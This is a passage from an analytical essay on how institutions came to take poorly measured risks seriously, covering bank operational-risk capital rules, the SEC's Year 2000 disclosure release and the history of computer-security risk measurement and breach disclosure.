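A capital charge affects decisions even if nobody believes that it measures the danger. Many banks judge their business units by profit as a percentage of the capital they use. Suppose a unit makes $60 million a year on $400 million of capital, a return of 15 percent. If head office assigns it another $100 million of capital for operational risk, the return falls to 12 percent. If the bank's target is 13 percent, the unit now misses it, and the head of the unit has to explain why. A manager can ignore a score of 5 out of 25 on a risk register without immediate consequences.

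The charge also gives banks a reason to hire specialists. Even a bank whose managers think the rule is foolish needs people to calculate the amount, defend the calculation to supervisors and argue for a lower charge. These specialists then have a professional interest in the category, and some of them will look for dangers that the formula misses.

Power concludes that Basel 2 had established operational risk as part of bank management while people still disputed what it meant and how to measure it. A category can therefore become part of an institution before its measurement is settled, if an authority defines it and attaches a financial cost to it. The Committee could do this by adding operational risk to capital requirements that national regulators already enforced. A regulator without such a system would find it much harder to do the same for a new danger.

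Recognizing operational risk did not guarantee safety, and neither did the risk committees that American law later required. A manager who wants a lower capital charge can improve the bank's controls, but can also adjust the model to produce a lower figure. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced that a trader's hidden bets had cost it €4.9 billion, several times what Leeson lost at Barings.

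### The retreat from internal models

The financial crisis exposed weaknesses in the advanced methods. According to PwC's *Operational risk*, some firms had too little capital to cover their operational losses, and internal models worked poorly for losses from misconduct. In 2016 the Committee proposed abolishing the models. Finextra's *Basel Committee issues proposed revisions to the operational risk capital framework* lists its reasons: modelling was "unduly complex", results varied too much between banks, and some banks had too little capital.

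The final Basel III rules of December 2017 replaced all the Basel II methods with one formula, which BIS's *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019) summarizes. The formula starts with the "business indicator", a measure of a bank's size calculated from three years of financial statements. The basic capital charge is 12 percent of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15 percent of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a basic charge of €270 million.

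An "internal loss multiplier" then adjusts this amount for the bank's own loss history. The formula compares the basic charge with 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over ten years. If the bank lost an average of €18 million a year, the two amounts are equal, so the multiplier is 1 and the charge stays at €270 million. If it lost twice as much, the multiplier is about 1.24 and the charge rises to about €335 million.

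Countries may switch off this adjustment by setting the multiplier at 1 for every bank. Canada counts loss history and Australia does not, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* from ORX, an association through which banks share loss data. ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules* reports that Britain will not count it either. ORX estimates that British banks' requirements for operational risk will be about 26 percent higher than under the current rules. Britain's new rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to ACCA, an accountancy body. Where regulators ignore loss history, the charge depends mainly on the size of the business, much as it did under the simplest Basel 2 method.

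By the end of September 2025, the new operational risk standard was in force in around 80 percent of the Basel Committee's 27 member jurisdictions. In March 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) reported that about 75 percent of members had implemented the outstanding Basel III reforms as a whole or would do so shortly. Later that month, *Finalisation of technical amendment and frequently asked questions* (Basel Committee, 2026) amended the operational risk formula. Banks and regulators have no common worldwide list of the types of event that count as operational risk. Sharif and Alexander (2026) report in *EBA supports global op risk taxonomy, but it won't happen soon* that the European Banking Authority favours one but other jurisdictions have different priorities.

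The United States has moved more slowly. In March 2026 its three federal banking regulators proposed replacing internal models for operational risk with a capital charge based on what the OCC's *Regulatory Capital* (2026) calls "business volume". The charge would be mandatory only for the largest banks. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Bank Regulatory Capital* (2026) explains that the proposal, unlike a 2023 version, has no loss multiplier, although operational losses would still enter the formula directly. The formula would count only 30 percent of the income and expenses from investment management and some other services, because these have had lower operational risk in the past.

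On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that the Fed should finalize the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). But the March proposal did not say when banks would have to comply. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reported in May that risk teams would struggle to get resources for the work without a deadline.

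## Materiality and a deadline: the Year 2000 problem

Regulators made banks hold capital against operational risk before anyone could measure it well. They set no capital requirement for the Year 2000 problem, but within about three years it went from a worry among programmers to something chief executives had to explain to shareholders. The SEC relied mainly on materiality, the test of what a company must tell investors, and in 1998 it told companies to apply that test in an unusual way.

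### A subtraction error

A program that stores years as two digits calculates a person's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year. For someone born in 1965, the calculation in 1999 was 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it became 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on the rest of the program, the computer might reject the record, stop working, or drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Programs use the same kind of subtraction to calculate the interest on a loan and the days left before a medicine expires.

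Storing years as two digits was a sensible choice in the 1960s. Martyn Thomas, who led the accounting firm Deloitte's international consulting on the problem in the 1990s, explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that data often sat on punched cards with 80 columns and that storage was expensive. Programmers did not expect their work to last until 2000. Errors appeared well before 2000, whenever a calculation crossed a century. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States, who was 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because the records gave her year of birth as "88".

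Specialists had raised the problem by then. In 1988 the US government's standards institute strongly recommended four-digit years for data that agencies exchanged. Most organizations thought the change would cost far more than the problem could, according to *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), the National Research Council's study of how the US Air Force handled the Year 2000 problem. In 1995 three people were working on it at Air Force level. One recalled that they felt like "vacuum cleaner salesmen" when they briefed the leadership. In a British survey of 535 organizations that year, 70 percent of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15 percent of senior managers were.

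The executives who ignored these warnings had understandable reasons. The repair would bring in no revenue and add no function, and the damage was years away. A manager who paid for it in 1990 would have had less to spend on projects that showed results, and might well have changed jobs before anyone benefited.

### Why it was easy to recognize

Four features made the Year 2000 problem easier to act on once people started to take it seriously. The first was a fixed deadline, 1 January 2000, which companies could not put off the way they might put off replacing an old boiler. Managers could plan backwards from that date, and most companies aimed to finish by December 1998 to leave a year to spare.

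The mechanism was also known. John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland and the best-known critic of the spending, points out in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that people with no technical training, including potential jurors, could understand it. Engineers could demonstrate the failure in advance by moving a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility tried it on a reactor's computers, which failed to recognize the date and shut the reactor down. Managers could therefore observe a failure before the deadline, which they cannot do with most dangers that have never happened.

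Each company could repair its own programs without a treaty or a scientific discovery. The work was expensive, but managers could estimate the cost. Estimates in 1996 ran from $1 to $2 per line of code, so repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost between $500,000 and $1 million.

Finally, companies depended on each other. A manufacturer that had fixed all its own computers would still have to stop production if its only supplier of some part had not fixed theirs, so it had a reason to press the supplier. Visa found that about 10 percent of card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. It asked its member banks to stop issuing such cards for a while, and later prepared to fine banks monthly if their systems still could not process them.

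One part of the problem lacked most of these advantages. Some microchips inside lifts, alarms and industrial equipment contained dates, and people could only find and replace these chips, not repair them. Newspapers liked this part of the story best, although very few of the chips relied on the century to work.

The four features do not explain why executives took up the problem when they did. In 1988 the date was just as fixed and the mechanism just as well understood, yet almost nobody in senior management cared. The approaching deadline surely helped, but something else must also have brought the problem to executives' attention.

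### What the SEC told companies to do

US public companies must include in their reports a section called "management's discussion and analysis", in which managers explain the results and describe known uncertainties. Since 1989 the SEC had told managers to ask first whether an uncertainty was reasonably likely to materialize. If they could not rule that out, they had to assume it would happen and ask whether it would have a material effect. Managers who trusted their programmers could stop at the first question and disclose nothing about the Year 2000 problem.

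SEC staff issued a bulletin on the Year 2000 problem in October 1997 and a tougher version in January 1998. Many companies still thought they had to disclose the problem only if the repairs themselves would cost a material amount. On 29 July 1998 the commissioners adopted an interpretive release, a formal statement of how existing law applies. They rarely gave guidance about one specific risk, though the SEC later did so for cybersecurity.

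The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) presumed that the Year 2000 problem would be material for "the vast majority of companies" and added that no company could reasonably claim not to know about it.

A company then had to disclose if it had not finished assessing its exposure, which included taking reasonable steps to check on important suppliers and customers. It also had to disclose if the consequences would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences". The SEC called this judging the problem on a "gross" basis. Managers had to assume that their own repairs would not be ready in time, and that important suppliers would not be ready either unless they had promised in writing that they would be.

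A company could reduce the result in two ways. It could subtract insured losses, but only if it had a policy written for Year 2000 losses and broad enough to cover all the risks. It could also largely finish its testing and its checks on suppliers, which was the surest way to avoid the duty to disclose because the company then no longer had to assume failure.

A company that met either condition had to cover four subjects:

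1. Readiness. How far the company had got with its computers and with other equipment that contained chips, and when it expected to finish each stage.
2. Costs. What it had spent and expected to spend, if the amounts were material.
3. Risks. Its "most reasonably likely worst case", or an admission that it did not know.
4. Contingency plans. What it would do if it was not ready, such as switching suppliers or building up stocks. A company with no plan had to disclose that.

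The commissioners suggested that companies describe their readiness in plain English, much as they would to their own boards. This gave companies whose boards had never received such a description a reason to prepare one.

The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure* (1998), published that November, explained that the third item did not require companies to discuss every possible catastrophe. They could leave out a failure of the power grid or the telephone network unless they learned that such a failure was reasonably likely. But if a company's sole supplier refused to say whether its parts would work, the company had to report that it could not tell whether its own products would work.

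### How judging before remedies changes the answer

Suppose a mail-order company makes a profit of $20 million a year. Repairing its order system will cost $400,000. If the system fails in January, the company will lose $9 million in profit before it can take orders again. The managers believe the repairs will cut the chance of failure to 1 in 100.

If they count the repairs, the expected loss is 1 percent of $9 million, or $90,000. Adding the cost of the work gives $490,000, about 2.5 percent of a year's profit. Most managers would call that immaterial and leave it out of the report. On the gross basis, they must consider the full loss if the system fails, which is $9 million, or 45 percent of a year's profit. They must then disclose it, even though the computers are the same in both cases.

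The first calculation depends on the figure of 1 in 100, which comes from the people doing the repairs. If the true chance is 1 in 5, the expected loss is $1.8 million, but investors cannot find that out. The gross test uses only the size of the loss, which outsiders can check more easily, and puts the burden on the company to show that it has dealt with the problem.

If every firm applied this test to every danger, reports would fill with disasters that sprinklers and locks already prevent, since a large enough fire could ruin almost any company. The test suited the Year 2000 problem because nobody had yet shown that the remedies worked, and because everyone would know the result within eighteen months.

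### What the filings show

SEC staff searched company filings for the phrase "Year 2000" and found it in 10 percent of the annual reports filed in the first four months of 1997. It appeared in 25 percent of quarterly reports after the first staff bulletin, and in 70 percent of annual reports after the revised one. This growth came before the July 1998 release.

Many of the new disclosures lacked detail. In June, the SEC (1998) published its staff's review of filings from 1,023 companies in twelve industry groups. It found that 78 percent gave no estimate of future costs and 64 percent gave no timetable. Two-thirds described the problem as not material, and only 9 percent thought it could be. A few weeks later, the commissioners took nearly the opposite view, largely because they and the companies differed on whether to account for remedies before judging materiality.

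Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, then wrote to executives at more than 9,000 public companies. "Time is short", he told them (SEC, *Chairman Levitt Sends Letter to Public Companies re Year 2000 Disclosure*, 1998). In December the staff wrote to 973 companies whose reports still did not mention the Year 2000 problem and asked them to explain the omission or amend the reports.

The staff also compared 349 companies' annual reports for 1997 with their reports for September 1998, which came after the release.

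| Subject | Annual report for 1997 | Report for September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion dates for stages of the work | 6% | 74% |
| Exposure through other companies | 32% | 87% |
| Worst case | 0% | 68% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |
| Estimated future costs | 19% | 60% |

The biggest changes were in subjects that the release specifically required, which is good evidence that the release changed what companies wrote. With the deadline nine months closer, some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, and the staff had no comparison group of companies outside the SEC's reach.

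The rise in disclosure is much weaker evidence that the release changed what companies did. A company can describe contingency plans in a filing before it has acted on them. The same limit applies to any count of filings that mention a danger, including current counts for AI. Nor does rising disclosure prove that disclosure caused the repairs, since a company might start work because of the deadline and then write about it because the SEC asked.

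Some of the work clearly came before the July release. The New York Stock Exchange had finished its project by the end of 1996, after seven years and at a cost of $30 million. In the staff's review of 1,023 companies, also before the release, 27 percent reported that they had completed their assessment and another 56 percent that they were in the middle of it.

### Who made companies act

Broc Romanek, an SEC staff lawyer who worked on the release, recalls in *Y2K* (2010) that Senators Christopher Dodd and Robert Bennett, among others, pressed the agency to use disclosure to find out how prepared companies were. Many commentators thought the release was a stretch of the rules on management's discussion, and Romanek concedes that "it probably was." In 1998 he gave two or three talks a month, often to hostile audiences. Senior managers did not want to make the disclosures. IT staff thought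 the SEC had not gone far enough, but many thanked it for making their bosses pay attention and provide money.

That last memory is the best evidence that disclosure led to repairs, because it describes how this happened inside companies. But it is one man's recollection twelve years later, and he does not say how many people thanked him. Romanek also believes there would have been "pure bedlam" at the turn of the century without the release, but he had no way to observe that, and he had helped write the policy.

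Congress moved before the SEC did. Representative John Dingell asked the agency about readiness in December 1996, which led to its first report on the subject. In November 1997 Bennett introduced a bill that would have required disclosure. Representative Stephen Horn began giving federal departments letter grades in September 1997, and the Defense Department got a C-minus. An Air Force official thought Horn "probably did more to spur this whole process on than anybody".

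Some regulators could do more than require disclosure. In November 1997 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, issued formal orders against three banks in Georgia over their readiness. In 1999 the SEC proposed to bar unready brokers from doing business. It set a target of 31 August, which 24 brokers and share-registration firms admitted missing. The SEC's *Disclosure Documents Indicate All Broker Dealers and Non-Bank Transfer Agents Ready* (1999) records that all 24 had certified by mid-November that they were ready. This evidence is still the firms' own word, though a false certificate would have been risky.

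Auditors also pressed companies to act. Thomas recalls that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients in writing that they would need proof that critical systems would keep working. Without it, the auditors might be unable to approve the accounts on the assumption that the company would stay in business. The letters set off a rush for assurances from suppliers. American auditors had a narrower duty, since their professional guidance did not require them to judge how the problem would affect a client's operations.

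Customers had the most direct hold over suppliers, as Visa's fines show, but suppliers' fear of lawsuits weakened it. Staff at one Air Force base could not get a yes or no from vendors who worried about liability. In October 1998 Congress passed a law protecting companies that shared information in good faith, and in July 1999 it gave a legal defence to companies that could document a reasonable effort to prevent failures. It is harder to credit insurers with similar influence. The SEC's rules gave companies some reason to buy a Year 2000 policy, but only a very broad policy counted.

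Press coverage helped raise money and attention, but it also led people to investigate the wrong things. Generals who had read newspaper stories called to ask about their cars. One Air Force unit had to find out whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000, and one of its members said of the whole exercise, "I wasted 10 months of my life".

*Crises and Revolutions in Information Technology* (2002) uses two theories of organizations to explain this history. According to organizational ecology, established organizations are slow to change, which fits the years of neglect. According to institutional theory, organizations do what the people they depend on expect, which fits the sudden activity once customers, auditors and regulators were all asking the same question. Institutional theory also fits the Land Cruiser case, since an organization acting to satisfy others may check things that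 pose no danger. But it does not explain whether customers, auditors or regulators mattered most.

The pressures came in the same few years and reinforced one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Comparing large public companies with private companies of the same size and industry would help isolate the SEC's effect, because the private companies faced the same deadline, customer pressure and press coverage. Small firms did much less to prepare than large ones, but they differed in too many other ways to make a good comparison.

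### The case that the money was wasted

Very little happened on 1 January 2000. Quiggin argues that most of the money spent specifically on Year 2000 compliance was wasted, including much of an estimated A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. He accepts that organizations had to repair a few critical systems in advance. For nearly everything else he would have chosen "fix on failure", the normal practice of repairing software bugs only after they cause problems.

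He also argues that people could have known this by the middle of 1999. Many organizations had already started their 2000 financial year without serious trouble, including some that were badly prepared. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, which left about twice as many for later. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

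This inference is clever but a little hasty. A count of zero one year could be followed by a small number the next, and companies mostly kept their failures to themselves. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 percent of companies said they had already had Year 2000 glitches, almost none of which the public had heard about. Still, those glitches support Quiggin in another way, because companies had evidently fixed them after they occurred, without much harm.

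Quiggin argues that managers overspent to avoid blame. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit if it saved money, and could expect a lawsuit if anything broke. Checking everything protected a manager either way, since a quiet New Year would look like success. Nobody lost a job or a court case afterwards for spending too much. He thinks this also explains why the alarm was greatest in English-speaking countries, where people rely more on lawsuits to settle who was at fault.

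The Air Force study supports much of this. *Managing ICT Risk*, its chapter on risk, describes senior leaders who would accept no risk, while their IT managers dealt with faulty software every day. One manager spent a week recertifying a system after a minor change because he could not guarantee that it would never fail. One official estimated that the Air Force changed up to half its IT items but only 2 to 5 percent of its other equipment, so most checks on generators, alarms and sprinklers found nothing to fix. The chapter still defends the leaders' choice as reasonable, given how disruptive they thought a failure could be.

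### The case that the repairs worked

The obvious reply to Quiggin is that successful repair would produce a quiet New Year. A trivial problem would produce one too, so the outcome alone cannot settle the argument. Anyone who claims credit for preventing a disaster faces the same difficulty. Better evidence has to come from cases where the two explanations imply different outcomes.

One such case is the faults engineers found before they made repairs. If the problem had been trivial, tests with the clocks moved forward should have gone smoothly, but many did not. Besides the Chrysler plant and the Swedish reactor, Thomas lists a British anti-aircraft missile system that would not have fired and an error on BP's oil platforms that would have caused significant disruption. BP told its consultants that finding this error alone justified its whole programme. Thomas sold this kind of work and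 chose his most striking examples, so his list shows that serious faults existed but not how common they were.

A second kind of evidence comes from faults that were missed. A computer system in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, after working perfectly for a decade. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing systems only after they fail works when failures are obvious and reversible, as with a jammed ticket machine, but this failure was hard to notice and its effects could not be undone.

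Repairs could also do harm. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours on New Year's Eve, and full recovery took several more days.

### What comparisons with low spenders can show

Quiggin's strongest evidence is that places that did little to prepare also had a quiet New Year. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999. Taskforce 2000, a British group set up to raise awareness, warned travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the date. Many small firms and schools had made no preparations. If repairs had prevented a disaster in the United States, one would expect Italy to have had at least a partial one.

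Italy did more than the warnings implied. Thomas quotes estimates that Americans spent $34 billion on the problem in 1999 and Italians $2.5 billion. There were no good counts of computers, so the analysts divided by telephone lines, a rough measure that gives about $195 per line in the United States, half that ($97) in Italy, and $38 in Venezuela.

Late starters also got help from early ones. Once a software company had corrected a payroll program, customers everywhere could install the new version, even if they had spent nothing on finding the fault. Early spenders also paid for automatic tools that cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few cents. A New York bank's complaint to a supplier in 1997 might have helped a Milan firm with the same supplier avoid trouble in January 2000. Quiggin doubts that this explains much, because the official advice was to check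 huge numbers of individual devices, which no supplier could do from abroad. He also asks why Australia did not wait and benefit in the same way.

The comparison is good evidence that the last part of the spending in high-spending countries bought little, given what everyone else was doing. It cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. Most of the evidence fits a middle position, in which repairing critical systems and widely used software was worth the money and inspecting sprinklers was not. The remaining dispute is about how much of the total went to each, and nobody kept accounts that would settle it.

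Companies also spent some of the money on things they wanted anyway, such as replacing old computers and learning what systems they owned. The Air Force study cites 2006 research which found that companies that had invested heavily in technology before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. These benefits make the spending look less wasteful, but they don't show that the danger was large.

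### How the attention lapsed

Organizations closed their Year 2000 programmes within months, including some that had planned to continue for years. The SEC had intended to review disclosures only until companies no longer faced material Year 2000 issues, so the duty to report ended with the problem. The project managers, budgets and board briefings disappeared too. Banks, by contrast, would have to recalculate their capital charge for operational risk every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

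*A precautionary tale* (2002) notes how little anyone discussed afterwards whether the expense had been justified. The Australian government's account of its programme ran to 17 pages and did not attempt to compare costs and benefits, and the American account ran to about 30 pages without appendices. The most common view was that the spending had been worth it "just to be on the safe side". Quiggin calls this lack of scrutiny collective amnesia and blames the earlier consensus, since almost everyone in authority had supported the policy and had no reason to examine it. Quiggin's essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, concludes that hardly anyone has changed their mind.

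The Air Force had hoped to learn from Year 2000 failures how its systems would stand up to an enemy attack, but too few occurred to study. It had slowly learned that a computer fault could be a problem for commanders and not only for technicians, but it then gave the job of protecting critical infrastructure back to its communications and computer staff. One officer complained that they were "fighting the same battles" that the Year 2000 staff had already fought.

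Companies kept some of their gains. More of them had a chief information officer who reported to a main board director, and they had better lists of their equipment. But many of the repairs were temporary. Programmers often kept two-digit years and made the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper than storing four digits, but it moved the deadline to 2020. In 2017 Thomas warned that nobody knew how many such systems were still running. In 2020, any that remained would have read the year as 1920 and calculated the age of someone born in 1965 as −45.

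## Measurement and incidents: computer security

Computer security never had a deadline like the one that made companies fix the Year 2000 problem. In the 1970s, a manager could put off protecting the machine room year after year, usually without anything going wrong. Specialists therefore tried to estimate the expected yearly financial loss, which managers could compare with the price of a safeguard. Their method spread through the US government, but its results were easy to dispute. Many executives took a serious interest only after thefts of money and customer records became public.

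### A yearly price for danger

The method is called annual loss expectancy. It appears under that name in the National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines for Automatic Data Processing Physical Security and Risk Management* (1974), which the Bureau wrote for federal agencies. The Bureau explained it at length in *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) and credited the work of Robert Courtney, an engineer at IBM. An analyst lists the events that could harm a computer centre, estimates how often each will happen in a year (F) and what it will cost each time (I), and adds up the products:

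ALE = F₁ × I₁ + F₂ × I₂ + … + Fₙ × Iₙ

Suppose an office's computer breaks down ten times a year and each failure costs $5,000 in lost work. The expected loss is 10 × $5,000, or $50,000 a year. A fire that is expected once in fifty years and would destroy $2.5 million worth of equipment and records has the same expected annual loss. As Soo Hoo points out in *How Much Is Enough?*, this measure cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones, although an organization may be able to tolerate only the small ones.

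Nobody at the office has ever seen a fire, so the figure of once in 50 years is a guess. If the analyst instead guesses once in 500 years, the expected loss from fire drops to $5,000. A sprinkler system that costs $20,000 a year and prevents the whole loss is worth buying on the first guess but not on the second. Ten years without a fire would do little to show which guess is better, because the chance of going that long without one is about 82 percent if the yearly chance of fire is 1 in 50, and 98 percent if it is 1 in 500. By contrast, one year's repair log gives a fair estimate for the breakdowns.

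The 1979 guideline saved analysts effort by rounding. They picked an impact from a scale that rose in powers of ten, from $10 to $100 million, and a frequency from a scale that ran from once in 300 years to 100 times a day. The breakdowns round to a $10,000 loss every 100 days and the fire to a $1 million loss every thirty years, and the table gives $30,000 a year for both. If the analyst moves the fire one step down the frequency scale, to once in 300 years, its estimate falls to $3,000 a year.

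The guideline also told analysts to ignore existing safeguards in this first calculation, because judging how well they worked was a separate job. The SEC later used the same idea when it told companies to judge the Year 2000 problem on a gross basis.

For events that had never happened, the Bureau recommended using common sense to estimate their frequency. In its example, staff could divert cheques from a payment system by changing a recipient's address unnoticed. Analysts should assume a theft every three years if one or two hundred people knew about the weakness, and one every hundred days if nearly a thousand did. The reasoning is sensible, but the expected loss changes tenfold depending on the analyst's estimate of how many people know.

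### Who wanted the numbers

A 1978 order from the president's budget office required federal agencies to analyse the risks to their computers, but the Bureau let them choose the method because the technique was still developing. GAO's *Managers Need To Provide Better Protection For Federal Automatic Data Processing Facilities*, a report by Congress's auditors, recommended that each federal computer site name a manager responsible for its physical security. That manager would use risk management, including a measurement of the risks, to decide what protection the site needed.

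In *Measuring Risk*, the historian Rebecca Slayton (2015) studied the American debate over these methods in the 1970s and 1980s. Regulators valued risk analysis because they associated measurement with objectivity, control and efficiency. Practitioners questioned whether the final figure measured anything, and they had reason to. According to Boise State's *Module 1*, a textbook chapter that draws on Slayton's history, two researchers at the RAND Corporation had worked out formal expressions for computer risk, but these were of little use because there were no data to put into them. In a study done partly for the Navy, the contractor System Development Corporation (1980) compared the accuracy of several methods' estimates and the staff time each method took.

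Slayton argues that the benefit of an annual loss expectancy came from the work of producing it. To estimate the loss from a diverted cheque, a team has to find out who can change an address and whether anyone checks the change. The team can then fix a weakness it finds, even if its final estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. But organizations were tempted to produce the figure without learning anything. A manager could file it and take no further action, whereas banks at least had to hold capital against their operational risk figures.

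A quantitative model could even weaken a security manager's case for more money. Around 2000, Soo Hoo built a more elaborate model from publicly available data on computer crime and found that only the cheapest additional safeguards were worth buying. He called this conclusion "very weak" because many experts believed that the data understated the amount of crime and its cost. Victims seldom shared the little information they had.

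### When everyone finds out at once

Political scientists had meanwhile developed an explanation of how problems without good measurements reach decision-makers. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described focusing events, such as a bridge collapse or an air crash, that draw officials' attention to a problem. Kingdon thought these events usually reinforced an existing concern, and led to a new policy only if a solution was ready and the politics allowed it.

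Thomas Birkland defined "focusing event" more strictly in *After Disaster* (1997). Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls mainly on one place or one group of people, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster and found that earthquakes led to more organized pressure for policy change than hurricanes did. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers ready with proposals, which hurricanes lacked.

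For most of the history of computing, thefts by computer did not meet the last part of that definition, and they could do harm for years without drawing attention. A bank that discovered a fraud could repay the customer and dismiss the clerk without telling anyone. Other banks then learned nothing from it, and the bank's own directors might not hear about it either.

### The first chief information security officer

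Citicorp's case did become public. In 1994 intruders working with Vladimir Levin, a programmer in St Petersburg, broke into the bank's system for moving corporate customers' money and tried to transfer more than $10 million. The bank recovered all but about $400,000. In 1995, the year the press reported Levin's arrest, Citicorp hired Steve Katz from J.P. Morgan to run information security. Katz is generally regarded as the first chief information security officer.

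Citicorp earned more than $3 billion that year, so the unrecovered money was about a hundredth of one percent of its profit. An annual loss expectancy based on that loss would not have justified a new executive. But corporate treasurers could move their deposits to another bank, and Katz later recalled that the job included visiting large customers to reassure them. Even executives who could not judge the security of a payment system understood what losing a big depositor would mean. Hardy and Maguire's idea of risk translation fits this case better than any theory in which the size of the theft matters.

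The title of chief information security officer spread slowly. Sony appointed its first global one in 2011, after intruders took details of about 77 million PlayStation Network accounts. Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States, still had nobody with the title in 2013. Such examples can exaggerate the role of breaches in creating the position, because companies that appointed a security officer without a breach get much less press coverage.

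### Laws that made breaches public

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state computer that held payroll records for about 265,000 public employees, including the state's legislators. Officials took weeks to discover the breach and more time to tell the people affected. That year the legislature passed a law requiring any business or state agency to notify Californians if an unauthorized person had acquired their unencrypted personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The law took effect on 1 July 2003.

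The law exempted encrypted data, which gave companies a cheap way to avoid sending notification letters, but it did not prescribe how to protect data. By making it illegal to hide other breaches, it helped turn them into events that customers, reporters and directors learned about together.

In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts and bought people's details. It notified only Californians because no other state's law required it. Officials in other states asked whether their residents were victims too, and the company then wrote to about 110,000 more people. In 2006 it agreed to pay the Federal Trade Commission $15 million in penalties and compensation. More than twenty states passed notification laws within about a year of the news, and by 2018 all fifty had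 one. The laws also gave more work to privacy officers, who often had to decide whom to notify.

ChoicePoint fits Kingdon's account closely. The breach gave legislators a reason to act, and California's statute gave them a text to copy.

### Target

The breach at Target alarmed chief executives more than any earlier breach. In late November 2013, intruders used a refrigeration contractor's password to enter the retailer's network and installed software on its tills that copied customers' card data. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the breach on 18 December, and Target confirmed it the next day, in the last week of Christmas shopping. The thieves had taken about 40 million card numbers. In January, Target said they had also taken contact details for up to 70 million people.

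Target had bought a system to detect malware. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Michael Riley and colleagues, Bloomberg Businessweek, 2014) reported that the system raised alerts before the thieves had moved the data out, but the security team in Minneapolis did not act on them. A company that lists its safeguards in a risk register would have recorded this one as in place, despite the failure to respond to its alerts.

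Target's chief information officer, Beth Jacob, resigned in March 2014. Gregg Steinhafel, the chief executive, left in May after 35 years at the company, and in June Target hired its first chief information security officer. An influential shareholder advisory firm recommended voting against seven of the ten directors, but shareholders re-elected all of them, and lawsuits against the directors failed.

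Many executives took Steinhafel's departure to mean that a chief executive could lose the job over a breach, though the evidence is less clear. Target was also losing close to $1 billion a year on a badly planned expansion into Canada, and he might have lost his job over that anyway. Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, disclosed a breach of perhaps 130 million cards in 2009, and its founder stayed on as chief executive for years afterwards. Even if the lesson executives drew from Target was partly mistaken, it may have changed their behaviour.

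Target eventually put the cost of the breach at $292 million, of which insurers paid $90 million. The company's sales were about $70 billion a year, so an investor who looked only at the final cost could reasonably have called the breach immaterial.

### What breaches cost companies and executives

Researchers have tried to find out whether the famous cases are typical. Most use event studies, which compare a company's share price after an announcement with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market. The early results varied widely. *The economic cost of publicly announced information security breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches between 1995 and 2000. Share prices fell by about 5.5 percent in the small subset of cases where intruders reached confidential information, while other breaches had no significant effect. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan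 (2004) studied 66 breaches and found an average fall of 2.1 percent within two days. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) studied 79 breaches of personal data and found a fall of about 0.6 percent, which soon faded.

The largest of these effects came from the smallest sample, which is a reason to distrust it. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) is a more thorough study of attacks on American public companies from 2005 to 2017. Share prices fell by about 1 percent over three days when attackers took customers' financial information, and barely moved otherwise. A 1 percent fall takes $100 million off the value of a $10 billion company. Shareholders would notice, though ordinary share prices often move that much in a day for no obvious reason.

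Event studies can include only breaches that were announced. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later revealed. Over about a month, share prices fell 0.7 percent for the disclosed attacks and 3.6 percent for the withheld ones. Companies may be hiding their worst breaches, or investors may be punishing them for hiding anything. Either way, the average loss from announced breaches understates what an undisclosed one could cost.

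Executives can lose more than shareholders do from a breach. *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (Banker and Feng, 2019) found that chief information officers were 72 percent more likely to leave after a breach caused by a flaw in the company's systems. If one in ten would normally leave each year, about one in six would leave after such a breach. The paper found no such effect when the cause was an employee's mistake or a crime. Boards seem to have held technology chiefs responsible for the failures they could have prevented, much as Mary Douglas's work on blame would predict.

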